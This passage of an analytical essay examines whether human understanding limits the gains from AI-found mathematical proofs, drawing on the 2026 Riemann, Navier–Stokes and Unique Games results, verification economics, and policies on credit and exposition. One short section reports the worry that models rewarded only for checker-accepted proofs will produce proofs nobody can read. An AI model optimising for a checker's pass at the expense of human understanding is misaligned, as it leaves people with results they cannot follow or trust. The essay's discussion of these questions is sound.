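Here $h$ is $30/150=0.2$. As $k$ grows, the second term in the denominator falls toward zero, and the gain approaches $1/h$. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to human effort in AI-assisted work, with $h$ now the share of the task that is new.

Once AI is 100 times faster at finding and checking, another tenfold improvement raises the gain only from 4.8 to 5.0. Cutting the time to understand by a tenth instead, from 30 hours to 27, would raise the gain from 4.8 to 5.3.

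The example assumes a single reader. If twenty people need to understand the result, the total falls only from 720 hours to 601.2, a speedup of 1.2 times. So the argument is strongest for results that a whole field wants to learn.

The argument also treats understanding a proof as a separate stage from finding it, which it often wasn't. Someone who spent 100 hours finding a proof usually understood it by the end. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, observes that publishing a theorem used to both announce it and show that somebody understood it. When AI finds the proof, somebody has to do extra work afterwards to understand it.

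### How cheap finding and checking have become

Finding a proof now takes little of a mathematician's time, as the argument assumes, but it can still be expensive. Tao puts the computing cost in the June round of First Proof at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem, and famous problems can cost far more. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result took as many as 10,000 agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. The agents needed only 88 hours, according to Gamburd, and their proof is 166 pages long.

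More mathematicians are also using AI. The share of mathematics submissions to the preprint server arXiv that disclosed a substantial contribution from AI rose from 1.4% to 14.1% between March and August 20, according to *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* (Cosme Llópez, 2026). Some of the increase may only be better disclosure, because in June the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, asked authors to report their use of AI.

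Checking a proof takes little effort once it is formalized and somebody has confirmed what it proves. In a small example from Cosme Llópez, a student had formalized some category theory in Lean for a bachelor's thesis. Agents then formalized the whole thesis and part of a paper by Cosme Llópez in a couple of nights, but the student and supervisor had not yet audited the new code in detail. Cosme Llópez concludes that formalizing now mostly takes computing, while two other tasks are not getting easier at the same rate: deciding whether a formal statement matches what the group intended, and understanding what the agents have proved.

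Without a formal proof, checking can still be the slowest stage. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a case study in Banach space theory, reports that AI made plausible arguments much easier to produce than to check. The hard part was checking that every step was correct and every cited theorem applied.

The first round of First Proof had the same problem. Together, AI systems solved about eight of the ten problems, but Daniel Litt said they also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" (Howlett, 2026, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, found the errors hard to judge because no human who knew what the words meant would make them. Those systems date from early 2026, and by October the best system was solving nine problems out of ten. There is now less garbage to read, but a reader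 still has to work out which answer is wrong.

This is a serious objection to the claim that checking takes little effort, because more than half of the papers in OpenAI's October release had no formal proof of the main result. In the example, the gain is only 2.9 times if people still check by hand. The objection will probably weaken as formalization gets easier, and *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* also expects easier formalization to shrink the verification bottleneck. In the meantime, the objection changes the argument less than it seems to, because checking by hand and understanding are both limited by how much time experts have to read. The 20 hours of checking and the 30 of understanding also partly overlap, since a referee who checks a proof by hand learns it too.

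### Whether AI also makes understanding cheaper

A short proof can already take longer to understand than to find. *Even more on AI and math* describes a problem in theoretical computer science that its writer posed in 2015. Ryan O'Donnell, a colleague from another area, gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and got a solution on the first try, after nearly an hour. The solution was more than seven pages long and had no formal proof. The writer, a specialist, could not see the idea behind it or keep all its notation in mind. Both had the AI look for mistakes, and it found none.

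In the end the writer, an expert, decided that it would be easier to solve the eleven-year-old problem again from scratch than to read the AI's solution. The new proof was two pages long and established something slightly stronger, but finding it took long enough for other work to fall behind. The AI still helped by showing which way the answer would go and by giving useful criticism of the new proof.

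The obvious reply is that AI can both find and explain proofs. A model that can find a proof experts missed for decades would probably be able to simplify it or answer a reader's questions eventually. A chatbot can also answer the same question repeatedly, at any hour. McBurnett thinks AI is already good at making proofs easier to digest, and points to how quickly people used it to explain and shorten the Riemann proof. He also describes a prediction by Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT that AI agents will distill a vast library of machine-found mathematics into a form that suits people. Klainerman, who is sceptical of grander predictions about AI, already uses it to explain papers and check calculations. He has to keep questioning and correcting it, because a plausible answer may not address the central difficulty.

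In the example, an AI that halves the time needed to understand a result raises the gain to 9.3 times, almost double what it would be if finding and checking took no time but understanding was no faster. So if the reply is right, better explanations are the most valuable thing AI could offer mathematicians. But understanding would remain the slowest stage unless it sped up about as much as the others, and a hundredfold speedup would mean cutting the 30 hours to 18 minutes.

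That isn't absurd for one expert talking to another. In August Tristan Buckmaster told Tao the main ideas of his work with Levent Alpöge on the equations of fluid motion in a half-hour phone call. According to Gamburd, Tao found the call "a refreshing change" from communicating through AI. However, Buckmaster had spent a year on the problem, and Tao had worked on such equations. Dana Moshkovitz needed weeks to understand the Unique Games proof, and then explained much of it to nearly 200 people in three hours. Both cases suggest that most of the effort falls on the first person to understand a proof. If so, a field needs someone to put in that effort for each result, but not every member has to spend 30 hours on it.

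AI explanations don't yet spread this way. Cosme Llópez notes that researchers talk to their own agents in private sessions, and that what they learn is lost when the session ends. If twenty people ask a chatbot about the same proof, each may have to find out which of its answers are wrong, whereas a good explanation written by one of them would save the other nineteen that work.

AI could also make understanding harder. Developers reward their models when a proof checker accepts a proof, and Gamburd points out that the reward is the same whether or not the proof is readable. He expects AI to produce proofs that nobody could understand in a lifetime. The Riemann proof doesn't fit this prediction so far, since a more readable edition with about 98% less code appeared within days. But even with the shorter version, nobody had explained the proof's central inequality from familiar results by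 early December. Developers could also reward short proofs, because length is easy to measure. Measuring whether a person has learned anything is much harder, because it takes that person's time.

### What a proof is worth if nobody understands it

In an essay inspired by the first results of First Proof, Litt imagines a world where finding and checking proofs takes no effort. Superintelligent AIs have stored every possible proof in a library, and human mathematicians can read any volume but cannot create a new proof. Litt thinks they would be "unbelievably excited" and get straight to work. "My job wouldn't even change at all," he told Howlett, because the job is to understand things.

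In the example, the library brings the gain to five times but leaves the 30 hours of understanding. Somebody also has to choose what to read, which the four premises leave out. A library of every proof contains endless proofs like those of $2+2=4$ and $2+3=5$. Klainerman and *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* both predict that choosing the questions will become a larger part of a mathematician's job. Choosing well requires some idea of what a result would explain, so it also depends on understanding, though not on reading every proof.

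Litt's library is good evidence of what mathematicians enjoy. It says less about what their work is worth to everyone else. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could prove that it always works only by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. With a bound that Eric Bach found later, the test needs at most about 106,000 trials for a 100-digit number. The proof of the hypothesis in November removed the assumption at once. People can now rely on the test without knowing why the hypothesis is true. (Mathematicians have had a slower test that needs no such assumption since 2002.)

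Most theorems have never had many readers. A specialist who needs a lemma often reads the statement, cites it and moves on. If people had to understand only one result in ten and could use the other nine without understanding them, ten results would take 12 hours to find and check with AI and 30 hours to understand, or 42 hours in total. Finding, checking and understanding all ten without AI would take people 1,500 hours, about 36 times as long. The gain depends heavily on the share of results people need to understand, which nobody has measured.

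Users outside mathematics may need even fewer proofs. Klainerman observes that physicists and engineers use the concepts, equations and methods of mathematics but rarely care about the precise statements of theorems, "much less their proofs". This supports the objection, since engineers lose nothing by not reading a proof. But the concepts and methods they use often come from a better understanding of a known result.

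Klainerman's example is the equation of degree five. The quadratic formula solves every equation of degree two using arithmetic and roots, but Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such general formula exists for degree five. Évariste Galois then explained why by connecting the question to the symmetries among an equation's solutions. His theory also shows which particular equations can be solved with arithmetic and roots, such as $x^5-2=0$, and which cannot, such as $x^5-x-1=0$. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's theory transformed algebra.

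The premise that the value of mathematics depends on understanding is too strong. People can use a theorem as soon as they know it is true, as with Miller's test. The ideas in its proof are valuable only to those who can reuse them. Until recently only people could do that, but now AI systems can too.

### Axiom's extension of the Riemann method

*Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) describes the Riemann hypothesis as the first rung of a ladder. Alpöge's proof also reached the second rung, the generalized hypothesis. The third, the extended hypothesis, is about number fields. A number field consists of all the numbers one can make by arithmetic from the fractions and a root of some polynomial. Adding $\sqrt2$, for example, gives the numbers $a+b\sqrt2$, where $a$ and $b$ are fractions. Each number field has its own version of $\zeta$, called its Dedekind zeta function.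 The extended hypothesis is that every zero of every Dedekind zeta function with real part between 0 and 1 has real part $\tfrac12$.

On November 29, nine days after Alpöge's release, Axiom announced a proof for two large families of number fields. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) covers every field whose polynomial has only real roots. It also covers the CM fields, a related family that includes every field made by adding $i$ to a field in the first family.

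| Polynomial | Roots | What is known about its number field |
|---|---|---|
| $x^2-2$ | Two real | Alpöge's theorem already covers it, because its zeta function is $\zeta$ times a Dirichlet L-function |
| $x^3-4x-1$ | Three real | Axiom's theorem covers it, and Alpöge's does not |
| $x^3-2$ | One real, two non-real | It belongs to neither of Axiom's families |

The proof follows Alpöge and Claude's method. It bounds one determinant from above and below, and the largest terms in the two bounds agree, which leaves a bound on a sum over primes. Axiom takes three published results as given, and Lean has checked the deduction from these to the main theorems. A label on the site that hosts the paper reads "Human understanding: some parts".

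The paper also uses earlier work that AI helped to produce. On October 12, *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner, 2026) proved that no Dedekind zeta function has a zero with real part above $1-\tfrac{1}{6000}$. Axiom's system AxiomProver generated the proof by following the strategy of recent work on a different conjecture, and verified it in Lean. Cureton and Thorner then lowered the limit to $\tfrac{31}{32}$, and Axiom used their result throughout its November paper. Within seven weeks, the limit for totally real fields fell from just under 1 to $\tfrac12$.

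This is the best evidence so far that new theorems can be proved before people understand the old ones. In nine days a company extended a method whose central inequality no expert could yet explain. If a person had reused the method this way, it would be good evidence that they understood it, but the label suggests that nobody at the company would claim to understand all of it.

The evidence has limits, though. "Some parts" means that people understood at least something, but the label doesn't identify the parts or show how much those people contributed. Alpöge had expected the method to extend this far, so Axiom knew what result to aim for. The three results that it borrowed were already in the literature, in the kind of established theory that Tao says AI depends on. The extension also stays close to the original argument. Nine days is too short to show whether AI can keep building for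 years on results that nobody has absorbed, or will eventually need the simpler concepts that people develop when they rework a theory.

If it can, human understanding won't limit how many theorems are proved, but it will still limit how many of them people can explain, teach or apply in ways the AI wasn't asked to try.

### Verification in economics

Economists have a similar argument about AI in general. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap, growth comes to depend on how much of that work people can verify. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing improves, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time. In their model the cost of verification is

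$$c_H=w\cdot\frac{t}{S},$$

where $w$ is what an expert's time costs, $t$ is how long it takes for a mistake to show, and $S$ is the expert's experience. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to fail. Experienced people can often foresee the outcome, but they also charge more. Suppose $t$ is 100 hours and an expert with $S=2$ charges \$100 an hour, so that verification costs \$5,000. An expert with twice the experience who charges \$250 would cost \$6,250, despite being faster.

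Verification in this sense doesn't include comprehension. Catalini and colleagues write that the binding constraint is "not comprehension but verification bandwidth", because someone who can judge one agent's work may not have time to judge the work of a hundred. They contrast their model with one by Agrawal and colleagues, in which the limit is people's ability to spot opportunities and recognize good results. That limit is closer to what worries mathematicians. Catalini and colleagues want people to know what an agent did and why, but only so that they can trust its work. Understanding isn't an output in their model, whereas Litt considers it the whole point of the job.

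Lean's check doesn't count as verification in their model either. Any check that people can turn into a measurement, such as a test that a program passes or fails, counts as execution, which AI makes cheap. In mathematics, that leaves people to decide whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the result matters and who deserves credit.

Mathematics is therefore a good place to separate the limit set by verification from the limit set by understanding. The Riemann hypothesis has a short, familiar statement and had a valid formal proof within a day of the result's release, but people were still trying to explain the proof two weeks later. So the need to understand a proof can delay people even after verification is complete, if they want the ideas and not only the theorem.

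The model is more helpful on where experts come from. Catalini and colleagues argue that people gain experience by doing routine work, so automating that work reduces the number of people who can later judge what AI produces. The specialist in *Even more on AI and math* had the same worry. The two-page proof would probably have been out of reach without years of proving related results, and a younger researcher who could press a button and wait an hour might never put in those years. Human understanding would then become scarcer as the need for it grew.

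Growth economists disagree about how much a slow human stage matters in the long run. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Jones and Tonetti find that growth slows when an abundance of one kind of work cannot make up for a shortage of another. Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth is possible despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI research, similarly finds that progress slows if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly.

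The 150-hour example shows why the two sides disagree. If understanding always takes 30 hours, the gain never exceeds five times. If AI halves that time every year, the gain rises from 4.8 times to 9.3 after one year, 17 after two and 30 after three. The gain therefore depends on how quickly AI improves at helping people understand, which these models don't measure for mathematics.

### Work that has no proof checker

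Most work has no equivalent of Lean. A lawyer usually checks an argument by understanding it, so AI can't easily take over the checking and leave the understanding for later. Catalini and colleagues warn that a second AI used as the checker may share the first one's blind spots. Where people must do all the checking themselves, the gain is closer to the 2.9 times in the last row of the table than to the 4.8 times in the second.

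Mathematics is thus a favourable case. In other fields, people may not know what to check for. Catalini and colleagues cite a large experiment in which Ju and Aral studied teams of people and AI. With AI, each worker produced 50% more, and the quality of the text improved. But the texts became much more alike, which Ju and Aral call a "diversity collapse". Someone who checked the texts one at a time would have seen only better writing. They would have had to compare many texts to notice the similarity, and there were now 50% more to read.

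## Who does the explaining and what the profession rewards

Explaining a proof takes an expert's time, and the mathematics profession has never rewarded that work well. Jobs and prizes go mainly to people who prove new theorems. Editors and referees work "voluntarily and largely without credit", as Tao puts it. This did limited harm while the person who found a proof could usually explain it. Now the proof may come from a company's model, and the people best able to explain it may gain little by doing so.

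### Credit for being first

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis blames an unwritten honour code among mathematicians, under which "definitions are worth zero points, expository work counts negative". Bessis, who left mathematical research to found a machine-learning startup, published the essay in April 2026, before the main events of the year. G. H. Hardy expressed the same attitude when he called exposition "work for second-rate minds".

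David Bessis uses his own career as an example. He made his name by settling a classical conjecture about reflection groups, but the original part of that work was a set of definitions from another of his papers, which he never submitted to a journal. He calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician.

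The code still worked reasonably well because solving a famous problem nearly always required new concepts, so rewarding the theorem also rewarded the concepts. Tao makes the same argument with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. AI systems can now reach the target without producing concepts that anyone else can use.

Early in 2026, the startup Math Inc formalized Maryna Viazovska's proofs about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, which had won her a Fields Medal. Members of the Mathlib community had been working on the same formalization for years and wanted definitions that others could build on. Math Inc drew on their work and finished first, with 200,000 lines of Lean that nobody could easily reuse. The volunteers could in principle have rewritten Math Inc's code, but Bessis says there is "no social reward left for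 cleaning up after them".

He once did something similar when he announced a theorem on the last slide of his final invited talk without writing out a proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would write one, but later realized that claiming the result had removed anyone's incentive to do so.

The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of Bessis's argument, because he had imagined an AI lab proving it within a year in two million lines of Lean. The proof came seven months later and was more than eight times as long. But Luke Sernau's group did shorten the code within five days, and several mathematicians wrote explanations within two weeks. Sernau's group works for Anthropic, though, which had its own reasons to want a better proof, and anyone who explains the most famous theorem of the year can expect attention. Bessis's argument better fits the AI-generated proofs on the Erdős problems website,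 many of which no expert has vouched for.

In the comments on the essay, a mathematics professor objected that colleagues don't seem to follow any such code and care more about what a person brings to their community. Bessis replied that there are hardly any large prizes or prestigious careers for anything but proving theorems. Both may be right, since mathematicians can admire good explanations and still base hiring on theorems.

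Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch expect this system to collapse. In *Mathematics of the Future*, which McBurnett quotes at length, they call it an "ownership culture", in which mathematicians compete to prove a result first and the winner has a lasting claim to it. They compare it to a city that uses gold as money. When strangers arrive who can make gold from other metals, gold stops being scarce and eventually nobody accepts it as payment. Etingof and Gerovitch think recognition should then go to exposition, teaching and synthesis, which Thurston had called "non-credit-producing" activities.

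Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July. He discloses this in the essay and says his views predate the job. Anthropic benefits if mathematicians welcome AI-generated proofs, so the connection is a reason for caution about the essay's predictions of what AI will do. It matters less for the proposal to reward explanation, which Thurston made in 1994.

The comparison with gold also applies to explanations, because AI can produce them quickly too, as Michael Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof showed. If universities began to reward written exposition by volume, they would soon have as much of it as they have theorems. They would need to reward something still scarce, such as a person's ability to answer questions about the work. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction for doctoral students. A student may get sophisticated arguments out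 of an AI with very little technical knowledge, so the output isn't evidence of mathematical judgment.

### OpenAI's offer to Buckmaster

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says OpenAI suggested that he turn its September proof of blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations into a paper that mathematicians could learn from.

Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year on related equations, with help from several AI models. On August 15 they obtained a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated version the most horrendous proof he had ever read. He and Alpöge verified the proof in Lean on August 22, then worked to understand it and make it readable.

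OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that on September 1 the company heard rumours that two of the seven Millennium Prize problems had been solved. The company set its newest internal model to work on all the open problems. The agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof on September 5, and the Lean check took another 17 hours.

Buckmaster says OpenAI made two proposals in calls on September 6. Under the first, he and Alpöge would publish their Euler result, and OpenAI would publish the Navier–Stokes result the next day. Under the second, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledging that an OpenAI model had found it. According to Willison's summary of this account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI would not have Alpöge as a co-author because he works for a competitor. Buckmaster declined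 both proposals.

OpenAI says it offered to release the results at the same time and to recognize the pair's priority, which resembles the first proposal. Its account doesn't mention a paper by Buckmaster. The two sides also disagree about where OpenAI's approach came from. Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before publication, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

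On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) argued that the offer left Buckmaster to do all the work of digesting the proof. Turning more than 100 pages of AI-generated proof into a proper article is "a monumental and thankless effort", theHigherGeometer wrote, and OpenAI's employees should do it. "Thankless" is too strong for this case, since a sole-authored paper on a Millennium Prize problem would bring plenty of recognition. But Buckmaster would have had to vouch for a proof he hadn't seen and leave out his collaborator. For most of the problems in OpenAI's October release, an expositor could expect the same work and much less recognition.

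OpenAI had little financial reason to wait for an explanation. Axios reports that the company put the cost of the result in the "millions of dollars". The prize is one million dollars, and OpenAI does not intend to claim it. Its stated goal was to report on the progress of its models, which an announcement and a Lean proof do even if no mathematician understands the argument. Economists would call the work of explaining the argument an external cost, because OpenAI creates that work but doesn't pay for it.

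The cost need not be large compared with what AI companies spend. If an expert's time costs \$10,000 a month (an invented figure) and each of the 372 groups in the October release needs one expert for a month, the total is about \$3.7 million, comparable to what Navier–Stokes alone cost. But money would not be enough, because only a few people have the right background for some of the papers, and they have their own research and students.

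OpenAI released the earlier unit distance disproof with a companion paper that explained it, but did not arrange anything similar for the 722 manuscripts in October.

The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the October release the next day (AHM 2026). It wrote that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", called the release of over 700 files "a demonstration of power", and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. A boycott would deny the company free expert labour, but the papers would still exist and need explaining. Specialists such as Dana Moshkovitz would have to choose between supporting the boycott and learning how a problem they had worked on for years was solved.

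The mathematicians whom the old system rewarded most have also criticized AI labs. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that 25 Fields medallists published a letter on September 11 accusing the labs of putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and passing on mathematical understanding.

### Limits on submissions

Theoretical computer scientists have started to ration experts' attention to new papers. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in the field, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under its experimental rules for 2027, nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

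In November the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in earlier years. With the same number of reviewers, each paper would get less than half as much attention. The limit of five papers per person mainly stops one person with an AI model from submitting a hundred. It does little to limit the total, since 333 people could submit 1,665 papers without exceeding it.

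The videos may help more. If each lasts 20 minutes (again an invented figure), a reviewer with ten papers can watch all ten videos in under three and a half hours and see which authors struggle to explain their results. An author can still read out a script that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt a video with a question. But making a video takes the author some time for every submission, while an AI-generated paper might otherwise take none.

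Lance Fortnow describes a similar proposal for hiring in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026). A group of theory faculty wants committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. A candidate with forty recent papers would gain nothing from thirty-seven of them, and would do better to spend that time understanding the other three. This would affect careers more directly than a conference rule, and an interviewer can ask about what a video leaves out.

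Tao suggests that journals could also use AI to filter out submissions with inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent writing, much as they already screen for plagiarism. He doesn't think such filters can replace human referees. The filters could save referees from the worst papers, but they would let through clear, well-referenced papers that none of their authors understand.

### The Leiden Declaration

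The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics (June 2026) asks authors to do more of the work that others would otherwise have to do. It grew out of a 2025 workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. Rodrigo Ochigame, one of the organizers, told Leiden University (2026) that the group spent several months bringing different views together.

The declaration has 23 recommendations for mathematicians, their organizations, funders and policymakers. It asks authors to disclose the tools they used, give precise references and provide formal proofs where feasible, so that reviewers have less to work out. It also asks authors to say in the paper when they can't establish who deserves credit for an idea.

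IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* highlights the declaration's warning that commercial interests could take over the research agenda. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology is also worried about secrecy. He told Scientific American that Google DeepMind announced its AlphaProof results in 2024, more than a year before the methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

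Timothy Gowers attended the workshop but didn't sign. Gamburd reports that Gowers fears "the possible destruction of mathematical culture" and sees no practical way to slow AI down. He would give more credit to people who explain and integrate machine-made results than to people who generate them. He imagines a future mathematician choosing a few results from a vast amount of AI-generated mathematics and writing a book about them. His proposal addresses the incentive problem more directly than the request for disclosure does, because even a complete list of AI tools doesn't give anyone a reason to explain the proof.

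The declaration also assigns credit and responsibility to people, not to automated systems. OpenAI took a different view in August, writing that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the result was produced. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes one of the declaration's authors, who found it "extremely political" of OpenAI's staff to take all the responsibility and none of the credit.

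OpenAI is right that a person who typed a prompt shouldn't pose as the discoverer, but readers also need to know whom to ask about the proof. A paper could state separately who or what found the argument and which people can explain it. The Navier–Stokes manuscript does neither, because it lists only "OPENAI" as its author. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian researcher, objects that this hides where the strategy came from and what the company's staff and agents each contributed. Buckmaster, by contrast, credited the basic idea of his own work to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

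### Should authors have to be able to give a talk?

Tao's rule is that authors must be able to give an expert-level talk on their result, which leaves the work of understanding it to whoever wants to publish. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it.

The rule would also help with attribution, because Tao requires the talk to credit earlier work correctly. OpenAI first said that the problems behind its ten August results had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American reports that experts found uncited ideas from recent papers in two of the most exciting results, and that OpenAI then changed its wording. Someone preparing to present those results to specialists would probably have found the earlier papers first.

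The rule would have affected the year's results very differently.

| Result | Who could explain it on release | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof, May | The companion paper's authors | None |
| HRT counterexample, August | Its four human authors | None |
| Unique Games proof, October | Nobody had shown that they could; Moshkovitz gave talks about three and a half weeks later | A delay of weeks, if OpenAI had shown her the proof privately |
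| Riemann hypothesis proof, November | Nobody in full, including Alpöge | A delay with no clear end |

The last row gives the main argument against the rule. If Alpöge had kept his files until he could give the talk himself, Rubinstein, Bartosz Naskręcki and the others would have had nothing to explain, and he would have had far fewer people to learn from. Until then, nobody could have used the theorem to remove the assumption from Gary Miller's primality test.

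Following the rule can also put mathematicians at a disadvantage. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a verified proof in August and chose not to rush out a Lean certificate with an unpolished preprint. After hearing that OpenAI had learned of their progress, they published on September 7, the day before OpenAI did. Buckmaster apologized for the writing and called the Euler paper "AI slop". Both groups could have written better papers if both had waited, but neither could be sure that the other would. A journal can refuse a paper until its authors pass the test, but it can't stop a company from posting a proof on its own website.

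The alternative is to publish verified proofs that nobody can explain yet, labeled as such. Axiom's extension of the Riemann result already carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". Tao himself lists Palomar, a registry of formalized proofs, among the new kinds of infrastructure mathematicians could use. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into Mathlib, which people can understand, and a second library he calls "Mathslop", made up of theorems with verified proofs that no human has ever understood. He thinks even those proofs may have significant value.

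A useful entry would give the exact formal statement, the people who had checked its meaning, any theorems assumed without proof, and the parts of the proof that someone can explain. Readers could then use the theorem without mistaking the entry for a finished paper. But the entry could get all the credit, as Math Inc's formalization did, leaving none for the person who would have made sense of the proof. So the label would have to come with something like Gowers's proposal, under which explaining a registered proof counts for more than registering it. Journals and hiring committees could still apply Tao's rule when they decide what to publish and whom to reward.

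A dated registry entry might also have helped Buckmaster and Alpöge. They could have registered their theorem on August 22, secured their priority, and spent the next few weeks on a paper they were happy with. Competitors would have learned from the entry that the problem was solved, but OpenAI had heard rumours by September 1 anyway.
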